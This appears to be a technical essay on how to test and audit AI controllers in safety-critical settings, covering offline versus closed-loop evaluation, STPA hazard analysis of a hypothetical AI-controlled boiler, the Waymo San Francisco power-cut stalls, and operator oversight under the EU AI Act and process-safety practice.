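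Salay and colleagues calculated the effect of repeated misses by a real detector that uses lidar (distance measurement by laser). It missed the car ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 ordinary frames. In their vehicle, the tracking software drops a car after nine consecutive misses, and five more frames without braking can cause a crash, so a crash takes at least 14 misses. Assuming that misses are independent, and allowing for sampling error, they put the chance of 14 or more misses during an approach of 55 frames at no more than about 1 in 87,000. If the misses were fully correlated, the same allowance would give about 1 in 15. They acknowledge that independence fails for unusual cars, because a detector that misses such a car once is likely to keep missing it.

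The crowded scenes show a second problem. The detector did slightly better in these, missing 4.5%, but there were only 67 such frames, so the upper limit on its miss rate was 11%. As a result, crowded scenes contributed nearly nine-tenths of the calculated risk, although they made up only about 4% of the test data.

A supplier can fix part of this in the laboratory by testing on continuous recordings and reporting the longest gap in detection for each person, as well as the share of frames missed. This requires far more varied data. To show with 95% confidence that the detector completely misses fewer than one person in 1,000, an evaluator needs to test it on about 3,000 different people without a single complete miss, and a million frames of the same 50 people would not be enough. Even a perfect record of the gaps cannot show how many misses the vehicle can tolerate, because that depends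 on the tracker, the speed and the brakes.

### Offline scores and closed-loop driving

In an offline or "open-loop" test, the model's output has no effect on its next input, but on the road it does. A car that drifts slightly left gets a slightly different view in the next frame, perhaps one that no human driver in the training data had, and may then drift further.

*Stabilizing Trajectory Outputs in End-to-End Autonomous Driving via SC-IMM Based Teacher Signals* (2026) credits Codevilla and colleagues with observing that offline results may not explain how a model drives. Wang and colleagues describe two later cases. In a 2023 competition, the winner of the open-loop ranking did poorly in closed-loop tests. A year later, other researchers showed that a simple network could match the best offline scores on a popular dataset using only the car's own speed and acceleration, with no information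 about the road.

Wang and colleagues then tested whether newer offline measures do better. They collected published results for driving models that other teams had scored both on recordings and in closed-loop simulation, where the simulated traffic reacts to the car. They compared the rankings using a correlation that is 1 if two rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other and near 0 if they are unrelated:

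| Offline measure | Models | Correlation with closed-loop driving score |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the human driver's path | 7 | −0.36 as published; about −0.14 when recalculated from the paper's data |
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 8 | 0.45 |
| Progress along the route | 8 | 0.83 |
| Combined score for safety, progress and comfort | 8 | 0.90 |

The first measure should be close to −1, since a smaller distance is supposed to be better, but neither figure is statistically distinguishable from zero. The combined score did much better, so offline tests have some use.

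The weak correlation (0.45) between the offline collision measure and the closed-loop score does not show that the measure fails to predict collisions, because the closed-loop score depends heavily on completing the route. All eight models also scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on the collision measure, so there was little difference to rank them by. The model with the best collision score came only fifth in closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for driving too slowly, but that explanation is doubtful because they also say that slow driving is reported separately under the scoring rules used for these figures.

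Eight models is a small sample, and the closed loop was a simulation, but other work has had similar results. *DriveE2E* (2025) tested five models both offline and in closed loop. The same model did worst in both tests, but two of the better ones ranked differently. Wang and colleagues also cite work by the robotaxi company Waymo, in which offline error was a good predictor of closed-loop failures within one family of models but not between different designs. Offline tests may therefore be most useful for comparing a new version of a model with the previous one, and Salay and colleagues' argument relies on this kind of comparison.

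*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, lists further reasons for the disagreement. Offline measures often penalise safe manoeuvres that differ from the human driver's, and they leave out the controller that turns a planned path into steering and braking.

### Offline scores and heating control

The gap can be even wider in buildings. In *Very Exciting*, Raisch, Koch and colleagues (2026) trained 12 models to predict indoor temperature, using three network designs and four kinds of data from 64 simulated houses. A controller then used each model's predictions to heat 32 other simulated houses for a month. Three models had been trained on data from ordinary operation, in which a thermostat keeps the temperature near its target. The other nine had been trained on data in which the researchers deliberately varied the heating.

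| Training data | Average error on ordinary recordings | Average error while controlling | Control cost (discomfort and heating) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary operation, 3 models | 0.03–0.08°C | 1.1–3.6°C | 4,597–81,198 |
| Deliberately varied heating, 9 models | 0.14–0.34°C | 0.14–0.36°C | 607–737 |

The three models with the best offline scores were the three worst at controlling a house. Across all 12 models, the rank correlation between offline error and control cost, calculated from the paper's averages, is about −0.6, so the more accurate models tended to control the house worse. Those three models account for the correlation, since there was practically none among the other nine. Error measured while the model was in control was a better guide to control cost, with a correlation of about 0.5.

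The likely cause is that ordinary recordings cover only a narrow range of conditions. A controller that heats a house differently from the old thermostat takes the house into conditions missing from the model's training data.

These houses were simulated, with perfect weather forecasts, but there is some evidence from real buildings. *Neural Parameter Estimation of RC Thermal Building Models for Model Predictive Control* (Raisch, Germann and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier comparison in a real building, where a neural network made the best predictions but control was best with a linear model. A model that predicts poorly can also be good enough for control. In *Humidity-Aware Model Predictive Control for Residential Air Conditioning* (2024), a field study, the controller saved energy during a 24-day test even though its model missed the peaks in electricity use.

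The boiler vendor's recordings probably come from plants under conventional controls, which kept a wide margin of extra air. A model could score very well on them without anyone having tested it at the thin margin it will create when it controls the boiler. The vendor needs readings from a burner that engineers have deliberately run with less air, in a well-ventilated test hall with the safeguard switched on.

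### Simulators, test rigs and site tests

The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 has separate clauses on checking the model, testing the system, and virtual and physical testing. Each successive kind of test involves more of the plant.

In a simulation, the model's outputs affect its later inputs, as they would in the installed system. The vendor can run a simulated boiler through a thousand winters, adding gusts, ageing sensors and sudden changes in heat demand, without risk of poisoning anyone. The vendor can also test settings outside the model, which may matter more than the model does. In *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), making the comfort limits strict instead of penalising discomfort raised a simulated building's energy use by 7% with one kind of controller and about 30% with another. With the same high weight on comfort, switching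 between three algorithms changed energy use by at most 2%.

But a simulator contains only what somebody put into it. The same study covers one building in one climate, with exact forecasts, and the engineers fitted one controller's internal model to the same simulation it then controlled. No real building matches a model that closely. If nobody programs a cracked sampling tube into the boiler simulator, no run will show how the controller responds to one.

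In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connect the real AI cabinet to a computer that imitates the boiler's signals. The test can reveal a reading that arrives two seconds late, a damper command on the wrong scale or a fallback that does not start when the AI's computer freezes. The flame, the flue gas and the wear on the damper are still simulated.

A site test includes the real flue, wiring and staff. Technicians can feed test gas into the sampling tube and stop the AI's computer while the burner runs. But they can test only a few conditions, and a test in July includes no freezing mornings. Rare events also take too long to appear. To show with 95% confidence that the safeguard has to act less than once every two years, the owner would need about six years of operation in which it never acts. The same problem arises over shorter periods in driving, where *Collision Risk Estimation via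 Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes that 50 minutes of recorded driving cannot establish a rate as low as one false alarm an hour.

### What an evaluator may claim

Good results on three well-known driving benchmarks are "different claims", according to *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, which recommends at least one test on real recordings and one in a reactive closed loop. An evaluator of the boiler controller can follow the same principle by stating in each claim what was tested and under which conditions:

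| Test | What the evaluator may claim | What the claim takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Model on recordings | This version's gas-air ratios stayed within a stated error on these recordings | For use in a plant, that the plant will produce similar readings once the model controls it |
| Closed-loop simulation | The controller kept the simulated flame safe under the listed disturbances | That the simulator reproduces the burner, the draught and the sensor faults that matter |
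| Hardware in the loop | This cabinet, with this software, responded in time and fell back correctly when its computer froze | That the real signals behave like the simulated ones |
| Site test | This plant, as connected on this date, responded correctly to the listed tests | For later use, that nobody has changed the plant and that untested weather and loads cause no new problems |
| Operating record | The safeguard acted this many times in this many boiler-years | For other plants, that they are similar and that staff logged every trip and bypass |

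The evaluator needs an argument like Salay and colleagues' to turn a result in the first row into a claim about the plant. A ratio that gives the flame too little air may do no harm for two seconds but could fill the flue with carbon monoxide in two minutes. The evaluator therefore has to find out how long the burner tolerates a bad ratio and measure how long the model's errors last while it is in control. Neither duration can be worked out from the average error over a winter of readings.

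## How far the examination should extend beyond the AI component

Nothing in the equipment marks the point where an evaluator can stop. To find out how long a burner tolerates a bad air-to-fuel ratio, for example, the evaluator has to study the burner. But the burner depends on gas from a public main and air from the room, and a fan with its own controller supplies the room's air.

One way to choose that point is to start from the harm and include whatever could contribute to it. The best-known method of this kind is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has developed since 2004. It assumes that accidents can come not only from broken parts but also from unsafe interactions between parts that all work as specified.

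The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes an example from the car ferries of Washington State. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off, as every parked car does on a moving ferry. The device disabled the rental cars on board, and the ferries stood idle until tow trucks had removed the cars, although no part of any car had failed.

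### STPA in the boiler plant

The first step is to list the losses that people want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the whole system that will cause a loss in the worst surroundings, which differs from IEC 61508's "potential source of harm". For the boiler plant, the losses are death or injury, damage to the building, and a lack of heating. There are three main hazards:

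- the plant releases carbon monoxide into the building;
- unburnt gas collects in a boiler or flue;
- the plant cannot deliver heat in freezing weather.

The analyst also draws the boundary in this step. Leveson and Thomas recommend including the parts that the system's designers have some control over. The engineers of a nuclear power plant control the release of radioactive material but not the wind that carries it towards a city. Similarly, nobody at the boiler plant controls whether someone is asleep upstairs, so the hazard is the release of carbon monoxide, not the poisoning.

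It is difficult to decide whose control counts. The vendor controls only the cabinet and the model, so it could follow this advice and examine nothing else. The plant's owner controls the ventilation, the safeguard and the rules for bypassing it. An examination of the installation therefore has to cover everything that the vendor, the owner or the site staff control.

In the second step, the analyst draws a control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands to what, and what information comes back. People and organisations appear in it alongside machines. In the boiler plant:

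- The AI controller commands the gas valve and damper, and receives the oxygen and temperature readings.
- The burner safeguard commands the shut-off valve, and receives the flame and carbon monoxide readings.
- The technician can override the AI controller and bypass the safeguard.
- The vendor's engineers change the AI controller by installing new versions of the model.
- The ventilation AI commands the fan.

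Just drawing the diagram can reveal a gap. Suppose that in this plant no signal runs from the bypass switch to the AI controller. When a technician bypasses the safeguard, the controller keeps running the burner with a thin margin of air, even though the protection is off. Neither tests of the model nor tests of the safeguard would reveal this problem. A simple remedy is to program the controller to return to a wide margin during every bypass.

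The third step is to find the unsafe control actions. A command can be unsafe in four ways:

1. The controller does not give it when the plant needs it.
2. The controller gives it when it causes a hazard.
3. It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
4. It stops too soon or lasts too long.

Analysts must state the circumstances that make each action unsafe. They also keep an action on the list even if a safeguard might prevent the harm, because the method requires them to consider the worst case. The boiler vendor therefore cannot remove a bad gas-air ratio from the analysis just because the burner has a safeguard.

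The last step is to work out causal scenarios, which explain why a controller might give an unsafe command or why the equipment might not carry out a safe one. These scenarios bring outside items into the examination:

| Controller | Unsafe control action | Possible cause | Item that enters the scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI controller | Cuts the air when the flame already has too little | A leak in the sampling tube raises the oxygen reading | Oxygen sensor and tube |
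| AI controller | Holds an old ratio for too long while the load changes | Its computer has frozen | The fallback to a fixed ratio |
| Burner safeguard | Does not shut off the gas when carbon monoxide is high | The same leak dilutes the sample | Carbon monoxide sensor |
| Technician | Leaves the safeguard bypassed after maintenance | The control panel has no bypass light | Bypass procedure |
| Vendor's engineers | Install a model whose margin is too thin for this flue | They receive fuel data from the site but no record of shutdowns | Remote retraining link |
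| Ventilation AI | Slows the fan while the burner is firing | It receives no signal from the burner | Fan and its controller |

The examination should include the carbon monoxide sensor and the retraining link because each can contribute to a release, even though the AI never reads the sensor and the link may be idle for months. It should exclude the monthly energy report, the lifts and the lighting because they cannot contribute to one.

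It is less obvious how much of the vendor's side of the retraining link to examine. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) proposes DeepSTPA, an extension of STPA that also analyses the control actions in a model's development. DeepSTPA identified more hazards, causes and remedies than ordinary STPA, but took longer and was more complex. For the boiler, it would be reasonable to include the vendor's tests of each new version and leave out the rest of the vendor's computing.

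### Comparisons with component-by-component analysis

The usual alternative is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which analysts list the components, ask how each could fail, and trace the effects up to the whole system. Fault tree analysis, another older method, works down from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

Leveson and Thomas's handbook says that in all the evaluations to date, STPA found every causal scenario that the older methods found and many more, in much less time. *Hazard Analysis of an Autonomous Container Handling System* (Heikkilä, Malm and colleagues, 2023) notes that the handbook gives no direct references for these claims. At least two published comparisons contradict them.

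Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, applied both methods to a car's collision avoidance system. FMEA found 21 hazards and STPA found 22, but only 13 hazards appeared in both analyses. Each method missed about 40% of what the other found. Different people carried out the two analyses, so the analysts may account for some of the difference.

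Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) made the other comparison in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*. They divided 21 students into three groups, and each group applied each of the three methods to a different system: a train door controller, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system.

| Method | Share of the safety requirements found | Share of the types of requirement found | Average time |
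|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree analysis | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

STPA did best here but was the slowest. The students had little experience of safety analysis, and professionals might work quite differently. The figures in the first column add up to 100%, which suggests they are each method's share of everything the students wrote down. If so, they show which method produced the longest list but not how many hazards all three missed.

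Heikkilä and colleagues compared STPA with HAZOP, a chemical-industry method for finding deviations from the intended design. Two small teams analysed driverless container carriers that share roads with lorries and pedestrians. The teams took about the same time and found mostly similar scenarios. The main difference was that HAZOP is based on the assumption that the intended design is safe, whereas STPA can also reveal hazards in a system that is working as designed.

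Comparing an analysis with the accidents over the system's lifetime would give better evidence, but *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) notes that such studies are hard to carry out.

The evidence so far favours using both kinds of method. STPA is good at finding the boundary because it follows commands and information from one organisation to another. But Leveson and Thomas acknowledge that a control structure usually leaves out purely physical relationships, such as how close two components are to each other. In the boiler plant, the oxygen and carbon monoxide readings would appear as separate arrows, although both samples come through one tube. An analyst using FMEA would list the tube as a component, ask what happens if it cracks, and find that both readings go wrong together.

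### Harm without any fault

Every design has operating conditions, the range of circumstances it is meant for. Engineers call an automated vehicle's operating conditions its operational design domain, which can include roads, speeds, weather, time of day and kinds of traffic. The boiler controller might be designed for outdoor temperatures between −15 and 35°C, loads above 20%, a certain quality of gas and a working fan.

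A system can cause harm outside these conditions, or in an unusual situation within them, even when nothing is broken. ISO 21448, a 2022 standard for road vehicles, addresses this problem as "safety of the intended functionality". It covers hazards that arise because the design's specification or performance is not good enough, as well as misuse the manufacturer could reasonably foresee. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions.

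Suppose a white lorry crosses in front of a car, against a bright sky. The sky is the triggering condition, and the camera's inability to tell the lorry from the sky is the functional insufficiency. The car doesn't brake, although its camera, computer and brakes all work as designed.

ISO 21448 divides scenarios into four groups by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Engineers can deal with known hazardous scenarios by improving the design or narrowing the operating conditions. They look for unknown ones through analysis, simulation and road tests, but can never prove that they have found them all.

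The boiler could have the same problem if the gas company switched to a richer gas, which needs more air per cubic metre. A model trained only on the old gas might add air too slowly when the load rose, and the flame would produce carbon monoxide. An FMEA of the cabinet would probably miss this because no component has failed.

### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo driverless taxis stopped mid-ride across the city and disrupted traffic (Torres, 2025). Videos showed several standing in the street with hazard lights flashing.

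According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars treat a junction with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. However, so many cars asked for confirmation at once that a backlog built up, and the delays added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

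At a hearing in March 2026, city officials cited a count from Waymo's data of nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes, according to the local television report *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). Bilal Mahmood, a city supervisor, said a video showed fire engines and buses stuck behind the cars. In January, Waymo had told a state regulator that stalled cars obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

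The city's dispatchers also had trouble reaching Waymo. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that they called the company's hotline for emergency services 31 times and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call. Waymo attributed the slow answers to the same surge in requests for remote help.

Waymo eventually paused the service, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves. The company linked the pause to the length of the power cut and the city's advice to stay off the roads. Mayor Daniel Lurie said he had phoned a Waymo chief executive to ask for the cars' immediate removal, and The San Francisco Standard (2025) suggested the call may have prompted the pause.

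#### What belonged to the working system

Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of automated vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure". A test of one car at one dark junction would probably have gone well, because a remote worker would have answered within seconds.

The outcome changes with the size of the fleet. In an invented example, remote staff can answer 10 requests from cars a minute and usually receive 4. During a power cut they receive 15, so the queue grows by 5 a minute. After an hour, 300 cars are waiting and the next one will wait 30 minutes, even though no car, computer or worker is performing worse than before.

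The number of remote staff was therefore as much a part of how Waymo's cars crossed junctions as the cameras were. Communications mattered too, including the hotline dispatchers used to get a car moved. It is unclear whether slow mobile data added to the delays. A journalist asked Waymo, but centro.co.il's *Here’s Why Waymo’s Robotaxis Freaked Out During The San Francisco Outage* (2025) was published without an answer.

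Traffic signals were also part of the system in practice. Waymo neither owned nor controlled them, but its staffing depended on most of them working. The cars affected one another too. In a post for Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, Bryant Walker Smith noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free them in a particular order. That is difficult if the company treats each car as independent.

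In ISO 21448's terms, a single dark traffic signal was a known situation with a workable response. The insufficiency appeared only when hundreds of cars encountered dark signals at the same time. Each car could therefore be within its operating conditions while the fleet faced conditions that its remote staff could not handle.

### Who has to notice that conditions have changed

How far the examination should extend depends on the car's level of automation under SAE J3016, the standard classification of driving automation. At level 3, the driving system must detect that it is about to leave its operating conditions and ask the driver to take over. At level 4, which includes driverless taxis, it must bring the car to a safer state without a driver's help.

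This works for conditions that a car can sense, such as heavy rain. But a car at a dark junction cannot detect how many others are waiting for the same remote staff. The company has that number, so it has to set a limit on the queue and decide in advance what the fleet will do when the queue reaches it. Waymo first responded by sending its cars information about regional power cuts, so that they could cross dark junctions with less hesitation. That deals with only one cause of a surge. In 2026, Waymo cars were again involved in gridlock, this time during the Fourth of July celebrations. The mayor then asked for statewide standards for major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

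A company can monitor a hazard and still act too late. Waymo followed the forecasts before a storm on 18 November 2026 and reduced its Bay Area fleet. By the time it paused the service at about 11 a.m., one car had blocked a flooded junction and the water had disabled another (The Machine Record, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*).

A regulator can also narrow the conditions in which a system may operate. The day before the storm, California barred Waymo from the state's freeways after its cars had driven through construction zones (CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company then stopped driving on freeways throughout the United States. Regulators usually act only after several incidents, so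 they cannot be the main means of detecting problems.

For the boiler plant, somebody has to decide which person or device will check each condition. The controller program can check the outdoor temperature, and an airflow switch can check the fan. Nothing on site measures the composition of the gas directly, so the owner depends on notice from the gas company. The vendor also supports a fleet of boilers. If a cold night causes trouble at 200 sites and two engineers answer the phones, most sites will have to stay safe without help.

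### The case against a wide boundary

An auditor who follows every cause will eventually reach the electricity grid, the training of heating technicians and the owner's maintenance budget. Nobody would pay for such an audit, and few people could carry it out. Heikkilä and colleagues found it very hard to judge whether a control structure contains every necessary element at the right level of detail. An auditor could therefore keep adding elements without ever knowing that the structure was complete. Some elements also seem obvious only in hindsight, as with the Washington ferries, since few people would have thought to include a ferry in an audit of a rental car.

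A wide boundary can also make it unclear who is responsible. If the vendor, the owner, the technician and the gas company all belong to "the system", each can blame the others when somebody is hurt.

A narrow audit can be thorough and still certify the wrong thing. San Francisco would have learned very little about a fleet with too few remote staff from a certificate that a car could cross one dark junction safely. Someone also still has to do the tasks that an audit leaves out. In San Francisco, firefighters were doing part of the fleet's work, though no one had properly assigned it to them. According to SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, a summary of the hearing by the city's transportation authority, both Waymo and city officials agreed that the removal of disabled cars relied too much on emergency crews.

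On balance, the arguments support a wide boundary, with limits on how deeply the auditor examines each item inside it. For example, an auditor can include the electricity supply by testing what the boiler does when the voltage falls, without inspecting a power station. Responsibility also becomes clearer if the auditor names one responsible party for each item.

### A stopping rule and a scope statement

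The following rule combines Leveson and Thomas's test of control with the idea of stopping at an interface. For each hazard, the auditor follows every command, reading and physical supply outwards, and applies four tests to each item:

1. If a wrong, late or missing output from the item could neither contribute to the hazard nor weaken a protection against it, exclude the item and record the reason.
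2. If it could, and the vendor, owner or site staff can change or inspect the item, include it.
3. If none of them can, record what the plant assumes about the item, who or what will notice when the assumption fails, and what happens then.
4. Stop following a line outwards once tests show that the plant reaches a safe state whatever arrives from beyond that point.

The fourth test keeps the audit finite. If the gas valve closes whenever the voltage is too low for the safeguard to work, the auditor still has to include the voltage drop in the analysis but doesn't have to analyze its causes. The stopping point can differ between hazards. For carbon monoxide, the auditor can stop at the closed gas valve, but for the loss of heat in freezing weather, the auditor also has to look at the backup power or heating.

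The test does not justify ending the examination at the retraining link. A new model can make the safeguard act more often while every ratio stays within the fixed limits. In San Francisco, the test would have led an auditor to examine the company's staffing as well as the car, because a car stopped in a junction in front of a fire engine is not in a safe state.

A scope statement records the result. It should begin with the hazard, the site, the software version, the date and the operating conditions. For the release of carbon monoxide from the boiler plant, the rest could look like this:

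| Item | Status | What the auditor checks or assumes | Responsible party |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model and controller program | Included | Ratios at all permitted loads; fixed limits; fallback when the computer freezes | Vendor |
| Oxygen and carbon monoxide sensors, with their tube | Included | Readings from test gas; faults that affect both sensors | Plant owner |
| Burner safeguard and shut-off valve | Included | Shutdown on flame loss and on high carbon monoxide | Plant owner |
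| Bypass procedure | Included | Who may bypass the safeguard and for how long; wide air margin meanwhile | Site manager |
| Boiler-room fan and ventilation AI | Included | Enough air whenever the burner fires | Plant owner |
| Remote retraining link | Interface | Who can send a new version; tests before release; return to the old version | Vendor |
| Electricity supply | Interface | Gas valve closes at any voltage too low for the safeguard | Plant owner |
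| Gas at the meter | Assumption | Pressure and composition stay in the stated range; a switch detects low pressure; the gas company announces changes in composition | Plant owner |
| Outdoor temperature | Assumption | Between −15 and 35°C; otherwise the controller program uses a fixed ratio | Vendor |
| Vendor's telephone support | Assumption | May not answer for 12 hours; site staff can make the plant safe alone | Site manager |
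| Monthly energy report | Excluded | Sends nothing back to the control loop | Vendor |
| Lifts and lighting | Excluded | No effect on gas, air or the safeguard | Plant owner |

The responsible party has to agree to each entry, including the exclusions. For example, if the vendor later uses the energy report to adjust the boiler's settings, it has to tell the auditor that the exclusion no longer holds. An item with no responsible party is a defect in the installation, even if the equipment works. The connection between the fan and the burner would have been a defect of this kind before the audit.

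## Whether the human operator is part of the system

The scope statement for the boiler plant relies on site staff to make the plant safe alone if the vendor's engineers do not answer the phone. It therefore treats the technician as a safeguard, like the gas valve. An auditor can measure the valve's reliability by tripping it a hundred times and counting the failures. The technician's reliability is harder to measure because it may depend on whether they are tired, on a break or unconvinced by the alarm.

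### User or component

On one view, the operator is an outside user who is free to accept, change or stop what the AI system does and is responsible for the result. United States aviation law treats pilots this way. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Madeleine Clare Elish, 2019) cites a federal rule that the pilot in command is "directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to" the aircraft's operation. This makes sense because a court can question a pilot but not an autopilot, and because a person may notice a danger that no designer thought of.

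On the other view, the operator is a component whose reliability the designer must establish. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, takes this view in its guidance on control systems. If a safety function needs an operator to act, the operator is "part of the safety related system", and the chance that the operator fails counts towards the system's probability of failure on demand.

The two views are partly compatible, because a technician can be a component in a risk calculation and still be at fault for ignoring an alarm. But if the technician is a component, somebody has to show before any accident that a person can do the job in the time available, which isn't required if the technician is only a user.

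### Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act

The AI Act takes something from each view. Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build the necessary measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee the system must be able to:

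- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must monitor the system and, if it has reason to think the system presents a risk, suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. It must also keep the logs under its control for at least six months and tell workers before it uses a high-risk system in their workplace. If it controls the input data, it must ensure the data are relevant and sufficiently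 representative, a duty that could plausibly apply to readings from an uncalibrated oxygen sensor.

If the boiler controller is high-risk, the vendor will have to provide a way to stop it safely and explain the small margin of excess air. The owner will have to appoint a trained technician who is allowed to stop it.

Neither article sets a response time or a success rate. The vendor can prove that the stop button works without knowing whether anyone is in the building at night, and the owner can appoint an excellent technician without knowing how quickly the burner becomes dangerous. An assessor could cite the word "effectively" in Article 14 to ask for timed drills, but the vendor does not employ the people who would take part.

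### Whether a human check changes the legal class

According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the Commission's draft guidelines say that human involvement has no effect on whether a system listed in Annex III is high-risk, because it cannot change the system's purpose or area of use. Cuatrecasas, another law firm, reads the draft the same way.

Yet in several of the European Commission's electricity examples, whether the system is in scope seems to depend on a person's involvement. The outage warning system discussed earlier is out of scope partly because it only gives the operator more options and does not act itself. An operator also checks the output of the anomaly detector discussed earlier, which is excluded too. A system that forecasts grid imbalances under a worker's supervision is also out of scope. The Commission accepts that a malfunction there could affect grid stability, but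 sees no direct link between the system and the harm.

The Commission could reply that only the purpose counts, and that the person's role is evidence of the purpose. A tool that informs an operator has a different purpose from one that disconnects a power line. The Act also makes human review relevant in places. Article 6(3), for instance, lets a provider claim an exemption for a system that detects deviations from earlier decisions, as long as the system is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper review.

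This reply does not explain why the other anomaly detector is in scope, even though a person makes the final decision there too. The Commission also points out that a false outage warning causes no outage, but does not discuss a missed warning, which could matter a great deal once operators have stopped checking for problems themselves.

A provider should not expect an operator's checks to keep its system out of the high-risk class. It is safer to classify the system as if the operator accepted every output, and then count the checks as risk reduction if there is evidence that they work.

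### How process engineers credit a response to an alarm

Chemical plants have counted people as safeguards for decades. In the conference paper *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)*, process-safety consultants Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026) point out that a person can recognise a false alarm and prevent an unnecessary shutdown. That would be useful in the boiler plant during a hard frost.

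They set several conditions for the credit:

- No single failure may disable both the human response and another layer of protection. An analyst also may not rely on operators to correct their own mistakes, because the tiredness or bad instructions behind the first mistake may still be there.
- The maximum time allowed for the response should be no more than half the time the process takes to become dangerous. It should also exceed 10 minutes if the operator has to go out into the plant, or 5 minutes if the operator can do everything from the control room.
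- Operators need a written guide for each alarm.
- Everyone who might be on duty needs training, including those who cover for illness and holidays, and the site needs records of drills or other evidence that they can finish in time.
- Somebody audits all this, typically after one year and then every five years.

The usual credit for an operator's response is a probability of failure on demand of 0.1, meaning that the response cuts the risk by a factor of ten. Bridges and colleagues accept this figure without further calculation only if the operator has at least 15 minutes, has explicit criteria and instructions, does not need other people for a critical response, and can tell whether the action has worked.

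Old HSE guidance also gives 0.1 as typical and allows 0.01 at best, for sites that take exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training and keep checking them. HSE's 2020 guidance for inspectors, *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, classes an alarm claimed to reduce risk more than tenfold as a safety instrumented system, the same category as an automatic trip. *Safety Related Alarm*, from the engineering users' association EEMUA, applies the limit to the whole function, including the operator's action. The 0.1 figure is more a convention than a measurement, and the 2020 guidance expressly leaves open how reliable an operator is.

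Some experimental evidence supports the condition that alarms be clear. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, on a simulator of a formaldehyde plant. One group of 22 saw every alarm with equal prominence, and another of 23 had a system that prioritised the important ones. In a scenario with a flood of alarms, significantly fewer people in the second group let the reactor overheat. In two simpler scenarios, the error rates did not differ significantly. Prioritising alarms therefore seems to help most when many sound at once, which is also when an operator is most likely to be needed.

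#### The boiler staff

Suppose a separate carbon monoxide detector in the boiler room sounds an alarm. If the burner safeguard has failed, the gas will reach a dangerous level upstairs 40 minutes after the alarm, so the technician may take at most 20 minutes to respond. On a weekday, the technician needs 2 minutes to notice the alarm, 5 to reach the boiler room, 3 to work out what is wrong and 1 to close the gas valve from outside the door. The total is 11 minutes, so the response can receive the usual credit, provided the owner has written the instructions and run the drills.

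At night the on-call technician is 35 minutes away and earns no credit. If somebody is on site for 50 of the 168 hours in a week, or about 30% of the time, the average probability of failure is:

(0.3 × 0.1) + (0.7 × 1) = 0.73

Earlier, the AI controller with an independent safeguard gave 0.005 hazardous events a year. An owner who claimed the full tenfold credit would report 0.0005, or one in 2,000 years. The correct rate is about 0.0037, or one in roughly 270 years, and it would be higher if the burner worked hardest on cold nights.

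The owner could improve this by having the detector close the gas valve automatically after 20 minutes unless the technician cancels the alarm. A technician on site could still prevent a needless shutdown, and the people upstairs would no longer depend on someone driving across town. The detector must not share the cracked sampling tube, and its alarm must not depend on the AI's computer. If the safeguard failed because the technician bypassed it, the analyst cannot count that technician's response at all.

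### How well people monitor and take over

A technician can more easily respond to an alarm than watch the AI and notice when it goes wrong, because people are bad at watching for rare events. According to *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, a 2025 commentary, even highly trained lifeguards become significantly less vigilant within 10 minutes of continuous monitoring.

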